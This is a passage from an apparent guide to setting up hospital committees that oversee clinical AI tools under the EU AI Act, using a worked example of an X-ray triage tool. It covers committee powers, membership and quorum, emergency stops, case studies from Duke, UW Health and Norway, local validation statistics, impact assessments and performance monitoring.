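Some existing bodies would be poor candidates even with new powers. A research ethics committee should stay independent of the hospital's operational decisions, and a data protection officer must avoid deciding how the hospital processes data. Procurement and IT security lack the clinical authority. The drugs and therapeutics committee has the wrong expertise, but its procedures may be useful. The quality and patient safety committee and the medical device group are better starting points. In the 2024 survey, 56% of American hospitals using predictive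 AI gave some responsibility for evaluating it to another existing body, the committee that manages decision support in the record system.

A hospital can also extend a structure it shares with other hospitals. The European Commission study describes an AI group that grew out of an imaging network of five hospitals in south-west London. With support from senior managers, the group chose one clinical problem, compared products on a common score sheet and tested its choice on local data from past patients. It then agreed a trial of six to eight months with the vendor before seeking long-term funding. For a hospital that can't employ its own data scientist, a network like this may be the only realistic way to test a tool locally.

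The example hospital could combine extending an existing committee with creating a new one by setting up the small standing committee it needs as a subcommittee of the quality and patient safety committee. The subcommittee would see incident reports and have an established route to senior management, but would keep its own agenda. Clinical engineers would record the X-ray tool and its current version in their existing register, and IT staff would report any update that adds or changes AI before installing it. Because the parent committee can usually only recommend, the hospital's management would have to give the subcommittee written authority to suspend a tool.

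A separate committee makes more sense if AI would leave the parent committee too little time for its other work, or if the hospital starts building its own models. A quality committee that meets mainly to discuss falls, infections and medication errors is unlikely to have the time or knowledge to supervise software development.

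## Setting up an oversight committee

Suppose the example hospital's managers create a small oversight committee under the quality and patient safety committee. Before the new committee meets, the managers have to write terms of reference that state what it may decide, whom it answers to, who votes, and who acts between meetings. The AI Act leaves these choices to the hospital, and hospitals that already have such committees have made quite different ones.

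### Advising, approving and stopping

*AI Governance in Health Systems* (Parker, Economou and Silcox, 2024) draws on a working group from six American health systems and on interviews with others. Some committees could only make recommendations, while others could approve or veto a tool. The final decision sometimes lay with the manager whose budget paid for the tool, sometimes with the committee, and sometimes with senior executives.

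An advisory committee is easy to create because it leaves the decision with the people who will pay for the tool and live with the results. But according to Parker and colleagues, executives who consider a tool a priority despite a negative recommendation may ask the committee to help find ways to reduce the risks. Although this could make the tool safer, the committee would then be helping to deliver a project it had opposed, and might hesitate to criticise it later.

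If the committee has the power to approve tools, departments must come to it before they start using one. The committee can attach conditions, such as restricting the X-ray tool to adults. It risks putting all its effort into the purchase. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) describes the process at Bryan Health, an American health system. A central workgroup decides which proposals need a full review. Five groups, covering clinical, IT, legal, quality and data questions, then each complete a 12-question assessment, and the workgroup combines the answers into one risk profile. Bryan Health was still defining how to oversee tools after deployment. A committee that could only approve tools could do nothing about the faulty X-ray update, because the hospital had approved the tool long before.

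The example hospital's committee therefore needs the power to stop tools as well as approve them. Chambers' *AI Is Scrubbing In* (2026), a guide by the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, likewise recommends that such bodies be able to approve tools, escalate concerns about them and retire them. The committee should not also set the hospital's AI strategy. Parker and colleagues leave that to executives, and a committee that chose which AI projects to promote would later have to judge its own choices.

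The terms of reference must also state which tools the committee covers. Duke Health, a university health system in North Carolina, requires staff to register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care, including formulas that clinicians wrote by consensus, according to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*. The committee at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, has a narrower scope. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) explains that it does not necessarily oversee AI in a federally approved device if the hospital cannot modify the model and its performance is well known. A European hospital should not copy that exception, because it could exclude the X-ray tool, the kind of product that Article 26 will require hospitals to oversee.

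### Placing it under the medical director, the board or IT

IT staff control the servers and see software updates first, so placing the committee under IT makes it easier to find AI hidden in other products. Duke first governed AI separately from other technology, then merged the two processes when it became clear that both involved looking for the same things, HealthLeaders reports. By October 2025 it had a single intake for technology decisions, with extra oversight for those involving AI, according to *Duke Health Tightens AI Governance, Scales Pilots* (2025). But an IT director usually has no authority over clinical practice, and has projects to deliver on time.

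The hospital's board can bind every department and is further from the managers who chose the tool. Chambers recommends that the committee report to an existing board committee, typically finance or audit, and have its own budget. The budget is a good idea, but a finance committee may care most about how much money the X-ray tool saves, so a board committee for quality would be a better choice where one exists. Either way, the board meets too rarely to handle a software update.

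A medical director can judge clinical harm and instruct most clinical departments. Brazil's rules place AI commissions under the equivalent post. But the medical director may also be responsible for waiting times and may have bought the tool to shorten them.

At the example hospital, new software could enter through IT's existing intake process, and the committee would decide on it under authority delegated by the medical director. The committee would report through the quality and patient safety committee, but could go directly to the board if the medical director overruled it. At least the coordinator and data scientist need some paid time for this work. Parker and colleagues heard repeatedly that health systems cannot go on relying on volunteers.

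### Members and votes

The committee in this example has eight voting members, the same number as in the earlier estimate of its cost.

| Member | Main contribution | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Two doctors from departments that use the tools | Judge how much harm an error or delay causes | Yes, one each |
| Nurse | Knows who receives alerts and what happens to them at night | Yes |
| Data scientist | Distinguishes a real fall in performance from chance | Yes |
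| Clinical engineer | Tracks versions, equipment and safety notices | Yes |
| Lawyer | Checks contracts, intended use and reporting duties | Yes |
| Patient safety lead | Connects incidents from different wards | Yes |
| Patient representative | Asks what patients know about a tool and would accept | Yes |
| Data protection officer | Advises on the use of patient data | No |
| IT and staff representatives | Explain technical limits and effects on work | No |

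The data protection officer does not vote, so that they stay independent. Whether the lawyer should vote is more debatable. The lawyer can vote on ordinary questions, such as whether to accept a supplier's new contract terms. But if the lawyer's opinion is that a particular use is illegal, the terms of reference should send that opinion straight to the medical director, because seven colleagues should not be able to outvote it.

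*Developing Effective Artificial Intelligence Governance Models* (Newman, Chornenky and Lubarsky, 2024) recommends including a patient representative. However, the health systems Parker and colleagues spoke to reported legal and practical obstacles to showing outsiders the full review, and trouble finding or training patients who could follow it. Some consulted existing patient committees or brought in ethicists who knew about patients' opinions. Those are reasonable stopgaps, but an ethicist employed by the hospital is not independent of it. One patient among eight voters can also lose every vote, so the right to see results by patient group and force a review matters more than the vote.

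Staff representatives appear less often in American committees than in European proposals. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital "In-House" Medical Device Development and Implementation* (2026) presents a framework that German researchers developed with clinicians, unions, insurers and officials. According to the paper, German employee representatives have a say when an employer introduces systems that monitor staff behaviour or performance. An oversight committee could trigger this right by collecting each radiologist's override rate. The framework does not give everybody an equal say in every decision, and the paper cautions that pretending otherwise could damage trust and slow the work.

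### Quorum and conflicts of interest

A *quorum* is the minimum attendance a committee needs to make a valid decision. If each of the eight members independently attends 80% of meetings, at least five will be present 94% of the time. But those five might include nobody who can interpret performance data. A better rule would require five members, including the data scientist, the lawyer and at least one of the doctors.

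With the same attendance, only 61% of meetings would satisfy that rule, so nearly five of the 12 meetings a year would lack a quorum. If the data scientist and the lawyer each had a deputy who could attend 80% of the meetings that the regular member missed, 88% of meetings would have a quorum.

Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid, because the radiologist who knows the X-ray tool best may also be the person who persuaded the hospital to buy it. Joyce and colleagues recommend two teams for each tool. A deployment team proposes and introduces the tool, and a governance team, with different members if possible, reviews the deployment team's work. At the example hospital, the radiologist who championed the tool could answer questions but not vote, like members with a conflict of interest on American institutional review boards. If no other radiologist were available, the committee could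 ask one from a neighbouring hospital to step in.

Members should declare shares, speaking fees, research grants and any bonus that depends on a tool's savings. Sometimes the whole hospital has a conflict. Some American health systems invest in AI companies, test their products and also buy them. Chambers advises keeping the investment and purchasing decisions in separate channels with separate records. Recusing individual members would not remove this kind of conflict, so the hospital would need an outside reviewer.

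### Overseers, emergency stops and appeals

The committee depends on each tool's overseers. At Duke, every AI tool has a clinical owner and a model owner, according to Joyce and colleagues. This division suits the X-ray tool, because a radiologist can judge the images while a data scientist tracks the performance figures. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* also calls for a named clinical owner, along with an institutional oversight body.

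A single named radiologist is not enough, because a 40-hour job covers only 24% of the week. The hospital therefore needs a trained overseer named on the rota for every shift, and a lead overseer who collects their reports. When any of them leaves, a successor must formally take over, or the committee may keep sending warnings to someone who no longer works there.

The lead overseer would send the committee a short monthly report on flags, overrides, urgent images that the tool left unflagged, and any times the tool was stopped. Overseers would report a suspected serious fault at once. The committee would tell them about new versions, known weaknesses and its decisions before these affected their work. The committee would report every quarter to the quality and patient safety committee, and through it to the board.

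| Who | May do alone | Must do next |
|---|---|---|
| Treating clinician | Disregard the result for one patient | Report it if it suggests a wider fault |
| Overseer on duty | Switch the tool off, entirely or for one patient group | Tell IT and the committee's chair immediately |
| Chair or deputy | Keep the tool off until the next meeting | Get the data scientist's written agreement before restarting it |
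| Medical director | Stop any tool | Give the committee written reasons |

Only the full committee could withdraw a tool permanently or restart one after a serious incident. IT staff would need standing instructions to carry out an overseer's request without asking a manager first.

Stopping a tool unnecessarily can also delay urgent cases. The X-ray tool moves about two urgent images a day to the front of the queue, so switching it off by mistake for a weekend would leave about four urgent images waiting in order of arrival. The chair should therefore review every stop within 24 hours, including at weekends. A sudden stop is more dangerous for some tools, such as monitoring software used during surgery. When the committee approves each tool, it should therefore decide whether one person may stop it and what staff will do without it.

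Departments should be able to appeal if the committee refuses or withdraws a tool, and so should an overseer who thinks the committee has restarted one too soon. The appeal could go to the medical director or, if the medical director sponsored the tool, to a board member with no stake in it. Ten working days would be a reasonable limit for deciding the appeal, and the tool should stay off in the meantime. From August 2028, neither a vote nor an appeal could waive the hospital's duty under Article 26(5) to suspend a high-risk tool that may present a risk.

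### Duke's programme

Duke used to rely on project teams to test their own algorithms, the oversight programme's director told Duke University. Its committee, Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight, began adding models to its portfolio in January 2021 and was managing 52 in 2022, according to *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022).

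Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* lists 14 members. The co-chairs are the medical school's vice dean for data science and the health system's chief health information officer. Three subcommittees handle regulation, evaluation, and implementation and monitoring. Their leaders include doctors, a biostatistician, a lawyer and the head of the research ethics board's office. The other members include two nurses, a surgeon and an innovation specialist, but no patient is listed. The list is partly out of date, because Duke Health named a different vice dean in July 2026.

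The programme reports to Duke Health's chief data scientist. Duke Health lists two leaders and six other staff for it, which gives the committee far more technical support than most hospitals could afford. But an executive responsible for data science may also want its products to succeed, which is one reason to include clinicians and a lawyer among the reviewers.

Review begins with registration and continues through checkpoints. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes four phases, including evaluation on past data and then a *silent evaluation*, in which the model runs on current patients without influencing their care. There is also a faster route, for which Duke Health's draft form, *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), lists the evidence a team might supply, such as a check against a small group of patients' records, a training plan, a monitoring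 plan and criteria for retiring the tool. At a later checkpoint, the team reports how the tool has performed and whether staff use it.

Once a tool is in use, staff at Duke report safety incidents through the hospital's existing system, where they can mark that AI may have been involved. Joyce and colleagues explain that a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI programme then join the normal investigation, alongside the tool's two owners. Serious events go to the programme's leaders. A separate record holds complaints that are not safety events, such as a tool that disrupts work. This reporting system would help with the portable X-rays, because investigators would see that reports about late readings from different wards involved the same software.

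The director told Duke University that a tool does not go forward if its benefits are unclear or it creates more risk than benefit. The rule is sensible, but the count of 52 models does not show how often the committee has applied it. The director also co-wrote both papers by Parker and Joyce and their colleagues, so their descriptions of Duke are not independent assessments.

### Wisconsin and Norway

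UW Health started with temporary groups, one for each AI project. Each group had the right expertise for its own tool, but nobody had an overview of all the models or applied the same standards to them. UW Health then created a permanent committee that is the entry point for new tools and appoints a subcommittee for each one. The subcommittee reviews the tool in detail and keeps meeting after deployment to check its performance. The main committee includes a law professor with expertise in ethics and staff from the diversity office, and it reports to existing clinical and informatics leaders.

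By August 2022, this arrangement had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy, across nine applications. Both retired tools had worked but were no longer needed. One had predicted busy days in an emergency department so that managers could call in another doctor, and it became unnecessary when the hospital increased its regular staffing as patient numbers grew. Liao and colleagues count the retirements, and the replacement of some models by better ones, as evidence that monitoring worked. This evidence is limited, because none of these cases shows the committee catching a tool that had become dangerous. Liao and colleagues also acknowledge that the committee may not notice AI embedded in broader products.

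The best-documented European arrangement for overseeing hospital AI is closer to a system of named overseers than to a committee. *Roles and responsibilities*, guidance from Norway's health directorate (Helsedirektoratet), reports that the Norwegian hospital trust Vestre Viken has appointed "AI radiologists" with specific expertise in the system they use. For larger organisations, the guidance suggests adding an interdisciplinary group to cover operations, clinical expertise, legal compliance, data quality and overall management. Technical staff would do the daily work, and lawyers and privacy specialists would be involved mainly in general management. The guidance does not report Vestre Viken's caseload or results.

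Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam, works with Duke on AI oversight. Duke Health's summary of their joint commentary describes the conditions for good oversight but does not describe a committee at Erasmus MC. The German framework gives three examples of hospital-built AI, including software that drafts discharge letters. Managers, developers, IT staff, clinicians and users took part in all three. The framework also calls for employee representatives and regulatory specialists, but the lists of participants include neither. All three projects stopped before clinical testing.

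None of these accounts compares harm to patients before and after a committee began its work, or between hospitals with and without one. Incident counts alone could not show whether committees reduce harm, because adding an AI box to the reporting form will probably increase reports even if care becomes safer. A group of hospitals could learn more by introducing committees at different times and comparing, for instance, how long urgent X-rays waited. Until someone does this, the case for a committee rests on the kinds of failure it could catch, without proof that it catches them. The voluntary AI certification that the Joint Commission launched in June 2026, which Chambers mentions, is too new to provide that proof.

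### Sixty tools and 48 reviews

The example hospital has so far had one tool. Suppose it now has 60, counting the AI inside its record system, scanners and office software. The committee meets 12 times a year and can fully review four tools at each meeting, or 48 a year. That is too few to review every tool even once a year, and reviewing each one twice would take 120 reviews, or 30 meetings.

The committee therefore has to sort the tools by importance. Reviewing the 15 most important ones twice a year takes 30 reviews and leaves 18 for new tools. The other 45 tools need *delegated review*, in which one or two staff members check a tool on the committee's behalf and refer it back if they find a problem.

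On a committee of eight members who each give four hours a month, a full review takes eight hours of their combined time. A delegated review by two people spending two hours each would take four. Delegated reviews of all 45 tools once a year would take 180 hours and no meetings. Reviewers should not oversee the tool they review, though they would need its overseers' reports.

The committee should decide which tools are high-priority by looking at the risk to patients, not just at whether the AI Act classes them as high-risk. Joyce and colleagues base the depth of review on how severe a safety event could be and how likely it is. The committee should also consider how many patients a tool affects, how much it does without a clinician, and whether anyone would notice its errors. The X-ray tool and a sepsis tool would clearly be among the 15. A note-drafting tool is usually outside the Act's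 high-risk class, but the hospital might include it for its first year if doctors use it for thousands of letters. Appointment scheduling can go to delegated review. A tool that is high-risk under the Act still needs a named overseer and monitoring, even if the committee rarely discusses it.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* makes risk classification the committee's task. This matters because a department that wants a quick decision has a reason to describe its tool as low-risk. The committee could keep some control by giving five randomly chosen delegated tools a full review each year. It should also require reviewers to refer back any tool that crosses a performance limit, causes a serious incident or gains a new function. If one delegated tool in ten came back, those tools would take four or five of the 18 places.

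The workload also grows. If the hospital adds 18 tools in the first year, retires none, and puts a quarter of them in the high-priority group, four or five more tools will need two reviews a year. Those take about nine reviews, which reduces the places for new tools from 18 to nine in the second year. If the hospital fills those nine as well, only four or five remain in the third year.

Moving stable tools to one review a year would be better than adding meetings, because members have other jobs. This would save ten reviews if ten of the original 15 tools qualified. The committee could also send simple new tools directly to delegated review, as Bryan Health and Duke do in different ways with triage and a fast track. Retiring unused tools would reduce the work further, but departments are unlikely to propose this unless asked.

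### Small hospitals

A hospital with 80 beds and five AI tools may have no data scientist and only one radiologist. Some health systems that Parker and colleagues studied had governance teams of one to three people. These teams sometimes concentrated on privacy, legal compliance, IT and the developer's performance figures, then judged local performance through small pilots or reviews after launch. This arrangement is realistic, but user opinions from a pilot would probably not reveal a moderate fall in a tool's sensitivity.

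The first step is to name one responsible person. Guidance for community health centres from CHCANYS, their association in New York State, starts with appointing an AI governance lead. That person can arrange outside help before a problem arises, for example from a university statistician or a lawyer at another hospital. The agreement with each expert should set response times, cover access to patient data and require the expert to declare any work for suppliers.

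Several hospitals can also share a committee. Parker and colleagues found that some large health systems reviewed tools centrally but left the final decision to each site, while others centralised legal and privacy checks and tested performance locally. Independent hospitals could divide the work in the same ways.

Suppose six small hospitals have ten tools each, but only 20 different products between them. If each hospital fully reviewed its own tools, the 60 reviews would take 480 hours at eight hours each. A shared committee could review each product once (160 hours) and ask for a two-hour local check at every site that uses it (120 hours), for a total of 280 hours. The local check would cover equipment, patients and working practices.

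Even with a shared committee, each hospital is the deployer of its own tools, so it must name its own overseers and be able to stop a tool without waiting for the other five. The committee should be able to warn all six hospitals at once, and supplier contracts should allow the hospitals to exchange test results.

A registry can add evidence that a small hospital could not collect alone. Joyce and colleagues explain that the American College of Radiology automatically gathers results from certain AI tools at participating organisations and reports back to each one. Such a registry can reveal wider trends sooner than a single hospital could, but someone at the hospital still has to read the report and act on it.

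### Signs of failure

One year of approving every proposal is weak evidence that a committee is a formality. If one in ten proposals deserved rejection, a committee that judged every proposal correctly would still have about a 15% chance of approving all 18 it saw in a year. Over three years and 54 proposals, the chance would be about 0.3%. Departments may also withdraw weak proposals before the vote, so the committee should record withdrawals and the conditions it imposes as well as refusals. If the committee has never changed a proposal, the hospital should ask an outsider to review a few past decisions.

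If the example hospital lost nearly five meetings a year for lack of a quorum, it would lose about 19 reviews, more than its whole allowance for new tools. Departments would then have to wait or start without approval. Repeated absences usually mean that members lack protected time, and reducing the quorum would hide that problem without fixing it.

If the hospital has never stopped a tool, that is also worrying, although it could mean that all its tools work well. The hospital can hold a drill to find out whether a stop is possible. On a quiet Saturday night, the overseer on duty would ask IT to switch off the X-ray ranking and time how long it took, with staff ready to sort the queue by hand. If IT asked for a manager's approval, or nobody knew whom to call, the committee would have the formal power to stop the tool but could not rely on it in practice.

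Other signs are easier to miss. Overseers may send no reports for months, or the same person may propose, review and monitor a tool. The register may also be incomplete. To check this, a committee member could pick one ward each quarter, ask its staff which software they use, and compare their answers with the register.

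## Overseeing one tool from purchase to withdrawal

The committee's work on a tool starts when a department first asks for it and ends after staff have removed it. The table follows the example hospital's X-ray tool, starting before the purchase.

| Stage | Who acts | What they need | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Radiology department, committee | Current waiting times for urgent images | Review the tool or refuse it |
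| Provider's documents | Radiologist, data scientist, lawyer | Instructions for use, test results | Proceed, ask for more or refuse |
| Local validation | Data scientist, radiologist | Past images with known findings | Whether the tool works here |
| Impact assessment | Lawyer, with the data protection officer's advice | Planned use, likely harms, patient groups | Which safeguards to add |
| Training | Lead overseer | Test images, shift rota | Who may oversee the tool |
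| Trial run | Data scientist, IT staff | Three months of current images | Launch, repair or drop the tool |
| Launch | Committee | Earlier results, a tested fallback | Start date and conditions |
| Monitoring | Lead overseer, data scientist | Quarterly counts, test results | Continue, investigate or stop |
| Updates | Clinical engineer, data scientist | Both versions, the same images | Install the update or wait |
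| Incidents | Patient safety lead, overseer | The image, score, version and times | Notify, restrict or stop |
| Withdrawal | Committee | A plan for working without the tool | End date and any re-reading of old images |

Fabio Dennstädt and colleagues cover much of the same process in their ten-step guide, *The EU AI Act*, which they apply to a fictional tool that suggests treatments to a panel of breast cancer specialists. Their advice on testing, training and updates is practical, but they include no trial run or withdrawal step. Their August 2026 deadline for hospitals is also out of date, because the amendment postponed the high-risk rules shortly after they published the guide in June 2026.

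### Intake and the provider's documents

When the radiology department asks for the tool, the committee should first find out how long urgent images wait now. If radiologists already read them within 20 minutes, a new reading order can save 20 minutes at most. If urgent images wait six hours at weekends, the tool could shorten the wait considerably, but so could a cheaper measure, such as asking radiographers to phone when an image looks urgent.

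The lawyer should also establish at this stage whether the tool will rank emergency patients, because that determines whether the hospital must carry out the impact assessment in Article 27.

Article 26, as reproduced by the European Commission, does not require the hospital to verify the tool's EU declaration of conformity before signing, although Dennstädt and colleagues say it does. The check takes minutes, however, and skipping it would be careless. Article 26(8) forbids public authorities to use a system that is missing from the EU's AI database. That database covers Annex III systems, so the X-ray tool should need an entry only if it also counts as emergency triage.

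The guide also overstates which documents a hospital can demand. It tells hospitals to review the provider's full technical file and says the provider must supply it. Under Article 11 (amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legislation database), providers write that file for national authorities and notified bodies. Article 13 entitles deployers to the instructions for use. A hospital that wants the validation reports or results by patient group should therefore negotiate for them in the purchase contract, while it still has bargaining power.

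The radiologist should read the instructions to find out which patients and equipment the tool is meant for, what checks staff must carry out, and how to switch it off. The IT staff need the input requirements. The radiology commentary *The AI Act* (2026) explains that departments often use software to check an image's resolution and accompanying data before passing it to an AI tool. Such software could keep children's images from reaching a tool meant for adults.

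The data scientist should ask what share of the provider's test images were urgent. If half were, software with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 90% would be correct in nine out of ten flags, and the provider could truthfully advertise that figure. At the example hospital, where 2% of images are urgent, about one in six of the same software's flags would be correct.

### Local validation

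In the guide's example, the hospital runs 100 past cases through the new tool to see whether its accuracy matches the vendor's claims. This test would reveal a major fault, such as software that cannot read the hospital's image format. It would give only a rough estimate of the X-ray tool's sensitivity, because 100 randomly chosen X-rays contain about two urgent ones.

Even 100 urgent images would be too few. If the tool flagged 92 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly lie anywhere from 85% to 96%. The example hospital can narrow this range by using every image its radiologists reported as urgent in the past year. If radiologists working without the tool miss 15% of the 800 urgent images, as assumed earlier, the hospital will have 680 to use. A result of 92% on those would have a plausible range of about 90% to 94%. A sample of perhaps 2,000 non-urgent images would be enough to measure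 specificity about as precisely.

The software can score these images quickly, so most of the work is checking that the old reports are right. The result will probably make the tool look better than it is, because the calculation leaves out the 120 images that radiologists missed, which are likely to be harder than average. Later scans and diagnoses can reveal some of the missed images.

The data scientist should report results separately for standard and portable images, and by age and sex. Dennstädt and colleagues suggest checking results for patients over 80, who are often underrepresented in training data. The committee should set its pass marks, for instance 90% overall and 85% on portable images, before anyone sees the results, because a department that already wants the tool can usually find a reason to accept a disappointing figure.

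### Which impact assessment the law requires

Article 27 of the AI Act requires a *fundamental rights impact assessment* only for systems that are high-risk under Article 6(2), which means the uses listed in Annex III (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 27*). The duty applies to deployers that are bodies governed by public law or private entities providing public services, with a separate rule for some credit and insurance systems. The guide's statement that hospitals must carry out the assessment for every high-risk AI system is therefore too broad.

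The X-ray tool is high-risk under Article 6(1) because it is a medical device, so the example hospital does not have to carry out this assessment for ordinary use. The breast cancer tool in the guide appears not to need one either.

However, if the X-ray tool in effect decides which emergency patient a doctor sees next, the example hospital would have to complete the assessment before first using it. A private hospital probably would too, because Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 96*, which reproduces part of the Act's explanatory text, lists healthcare as an area in which private entities may provide public services. Recitals help courts interpret the law but do not create duties.

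For the emergency version of the tool, the assessment would describe:

- how the emergency department uses the ranking;
- how long and how often it will do so;
- which patients the ranking affects, including those too ill for a standard X-ray;
- the specific harms, above all a late diagnosis;
- how staff will oversee the tool under the provider's instructions;
- what the hospital will do if harm occurs, including how patients can complain.

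The hospital must send the results to the market surveillance authority on a template that the EU's AI Office is to provide. It can rely on an earlier assessment for a similar case, but must update the information when something relevant changes. Since the 2026 amendment, it can also refer to the matching parts of its data protection impact assessment instead of repeating them.

The data protection assessment is a separate duty that applies in either case, and Article 26(9) requires deployers to use the provider's information when they prepare it.

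It still makes sense to ask which patients an ordinary device might serve badly. A hospital that wants a method can borrow from *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the civil-society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights. The guide has five phases and is mainly for public bodies, but any organisation can use it.

In the guide's example, the hospital learns from the documents that the breast cancer tool was trained mainly on North American and European patients. It responds by telling clinicians to apply extra scrutiny when the patient is of Asian or African descent and by logging their overrides. This is weak protection because clinicians in experiments often followed wrong advice. It would be better to measure the tool's accuracy for those patients first and, if the results were poor, not use it for them.

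### Training and naming overseers

Overseers need real competence under Article 26(2), and attendance at a lecture is poor evidence that someone is ready for the role.

The guide recommends hands-on sessions with cases the tool gets right and cases where it is known to fail. For the X-ray tool, the lead overseer could ask each candidate to explain what a flag means, say which patients the tool is not meant for, spot urgent findings on unflagged images, and switch the ranking off. People who cannot yet do this should practise before joining the rota.

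Each shift should have one overseer with a named deputy. Gaube and colleagues tested their oversight template on a hiring system and found that, with two designated overseers, each might leave the work to the other.

### The trial run and launch

For three months the tool scores every new image, but radiologists see no flags and the queue stays in order of arrival. Unlike a test on old images, this trial run can show whether scores arrive before a radiologist opens the image, whether some machines send files the software rejects, and what happens when the network fails.

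It also provides the hospital's fairest measurement of sensitivity. The radiologists do not know which images the tool flagged, so the tool cannot influence which urgent findings they report. After launch, radiologists who rely on the tool may find more of the flagged urgent images and fewer of the unflagged ones. With the catch rates assumed earlier (95% and 50%), the measured sensitivity would rise from 92% to almost 96% without any change to the software. If the tool seems to improve after launch without an update, the hospital should check whether its radiologists are paying less attention to unflagged images.

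If the tool works, about 184 urgent images that it could have moved forward will stay in the ordinary queue during the three-month trial. This delay is a reason not to extend the trial without a specific question to answer.

Article 26(7) will require the hospital to inform workers' representatives and the affected staff before launch. Under Article 26(11), deployers must also inform people when an Annex III system helps make decisions about them, which would include patients if the tool is used for emergency triage. For other patients, the guide recommends a short notice on the hospital's website as a courtesy.

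The committee could start the ranking on weekdays, when the lead overseer is in the building, and add nights and weekends after a month without serious problems. The committee's written approval should name the software version, the threshold, the patients covered and the results that would trigger a review.

### What quarterly figures can detect

The example hospital has about 200 urgent X-rays a quarter. At a sensitivity of 92%, the tool would leave about 16 of them unflagged, but the number will vary by chance. The data scientist wants an alarm that rarely goes off when nothing is wrong and usually goes off when sensitivity has fallen to 85%.

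A common choice is to accept a false alarm in about one quarter in 20. The number 1.645 in the calculation below corresponds to that choice:

0.92 − 1.645 × √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.888

The alarm therefore goes off when measured sensitivity drops below 88.8%, which means the tool has failed to flag at least 23 urgent images that quarter. If sensitivity has really fallen to 85%, the chance that the alarm goes off in a single quarter is about 94%. Each quarter at 85% leaves about 14 more urgent images in the ordinary queue, so even a fault that the hospital notices promptly will have affected patients.

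This calculation assumes that radiologists read every image and find every urgent one. If they find 95% of flagged urgent images but only half of the unflagged ones, a tool whose sensitivity has fallen to 85% will appear to have a sensitivity of 91.5%, so the alarm would usually not go off.

The number of flags is a quicker signal because it does not depend on anyone's report. The hospital expects about 13 a day, so a day without any almost certainly means something has broken. But a gradual loss of sensitivity is hard to detect from flag counts. A fall from 92% to 85% would remove only about one flag a week from a total of roughly 90, which already varies by about nine.

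### Small patient groups

If one group of patients, such as those over 90, accounts for 20 urgent images a quarter, the same calculation sets the alarm at about 82%, so it goes off when four or more of those images are unflagged. If the true rate for that group fell to 85%, the alarm would go off only about 35% of the time. The table compares this with other ways of using the data.

| Data and alarm | Urgent images | False alarms | Chance of noticing a fall to 85% |
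|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital, one quarter, 23 or more unflagged | 200 | 5% | 94% |
| Small group, one quarter, 4 or more | 20 | 7% | 35% |
| Small group, one quarter, 3 or more | 20 | 21% | 60% |
| Small group, one year, 11 or more | 80 | 5% | 67% |
| Same group at ten hospitals, one quarter, 23 or more | 200 | 5% | 94% |

A lower alarm threshold is reasonable if crossing it leads only to a closer look. A radiologist can review three unflagged images in minutes and may see at once that they share a feature, such as an unusual position or the same machine. Switching off the tool on such evidence would make little sense, because this alarm would go off by chance in about one of every five quarters.

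Waiting a year improves the odds of detecting a fault but leaves patients exposed to it for longer. Sharing results between hospitals is faster, provided they use the same version of the tool and the fault affects them all. Before launch and before each update, the hospital can also test the tool on several years of old images from the group, which is the only way to get a large number of images locally without waiting.

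Checking more groups brings more false alarms. If the hospital monitored ten separate groups of this size with the four-image alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a quarter would be about 52%. The committee should choose the groups in advance, where there is a plausible reason to expect poor performance, and treat an alarm in any other group as a reason to test further.

Checking for bias in some groups also raises a data protection problem. If a hospital uses sensitive data for this, such as ethnic origin, the EU rules published on EUR-Lex require it to delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, and forbid it to pass the data to other parties. Hospitals that want to pool results by ethnic group should therefore exchange totals rather than patients' records. They should take care even with totals when a group is so small that someone could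 recognise a patient.

When a patient group still has too few cases to assess the tool's performance, the hospital should say so in its monitoring report. Twenty cases without an alarm do not show that the tool works well for that group. If errors would be especially dangerous for those patients, radiologists can read all their images first, whatever the tool's score.

### Why override rates mislead

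In the guide's example, the hospital sends its board a quarterly dashboard that includes how often clinicians override the tool, a figure that is easy to collect but hard to interpret.

Radiologists should disagree with about 84% of the X-ray tool's flags, because only 736 of its 4,656 flags a year are correct. If they disagreed with only 60%, they would report more than 1,100 urgent findings a year that were not there. A manager who expected a good tool to have a low override rate would mistake the 60% for the better result.

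The rate on unflagged images is also ambiguous because it depends on both how many urgent images the tool misses and how many of those radiologists find. Suppose that radiologists report an urgent finding on 32 unflagged images in a year. The dashboard would display the same number whether the tool missed 32 urgent images and alert radiologists found them all, or it missed 64 and inattentive radiologists found half.

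A *blind second read* can help to tell them apart. A second radiologist reads the image without seeing the flag or the first report, and a third settles any disagreement. If radiologists miss 32 urgent findings among 35,344 unflagged images, a second reader would have to read about 1,100 of these images at random to find one missed finding. It is far more efficient to choose unflagged X-rays from patients who had a chest scan, needed a chest drain or returned to hospital within a week of the X-ray.

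*Planted test cases* measure attention more directly. Using old images in a test system, the hospital could give radiologists 20 urgent images that the tool had failed to flag, mixed with normal ones. Radiologists with an 85% catch rate would find at least 14 of the 20 about 98% of the time, while those with a 50% catch rate would do so about 6% of the time. In AESIA's insulin pump example, the doctor has to spot the planted error, mark it as wrong and give the correct dose. The hospital could likewise ask radiologists to mark the image and state the finding, since a vague suspicion might not change a patient's care.

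People who know they are taking a test probably look harder than usual, so good test results are weaker evidence than bad ones. The hospital should compare them with the blind second reads. Reading times are also useful evidence. If radiologists spend half as long on unflagged images as they did during the trial run, the lead overseer should find out why, although some of the reduction may be legitimate.

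An override rate is still useful for noticing change. If it suddenly doubles after an update, someone should review the images. The rate should not become a target, because staff can easily reach any override rate that managers ask for.

### Updates

Dennstädt and colleagues advise hospitals not to install an update until the committee has the new documents and a technical expert has confirmed that performance has not worsened. The hospital's own test should compare both versions on the same images, so that differences between patient groups do not affect the result.

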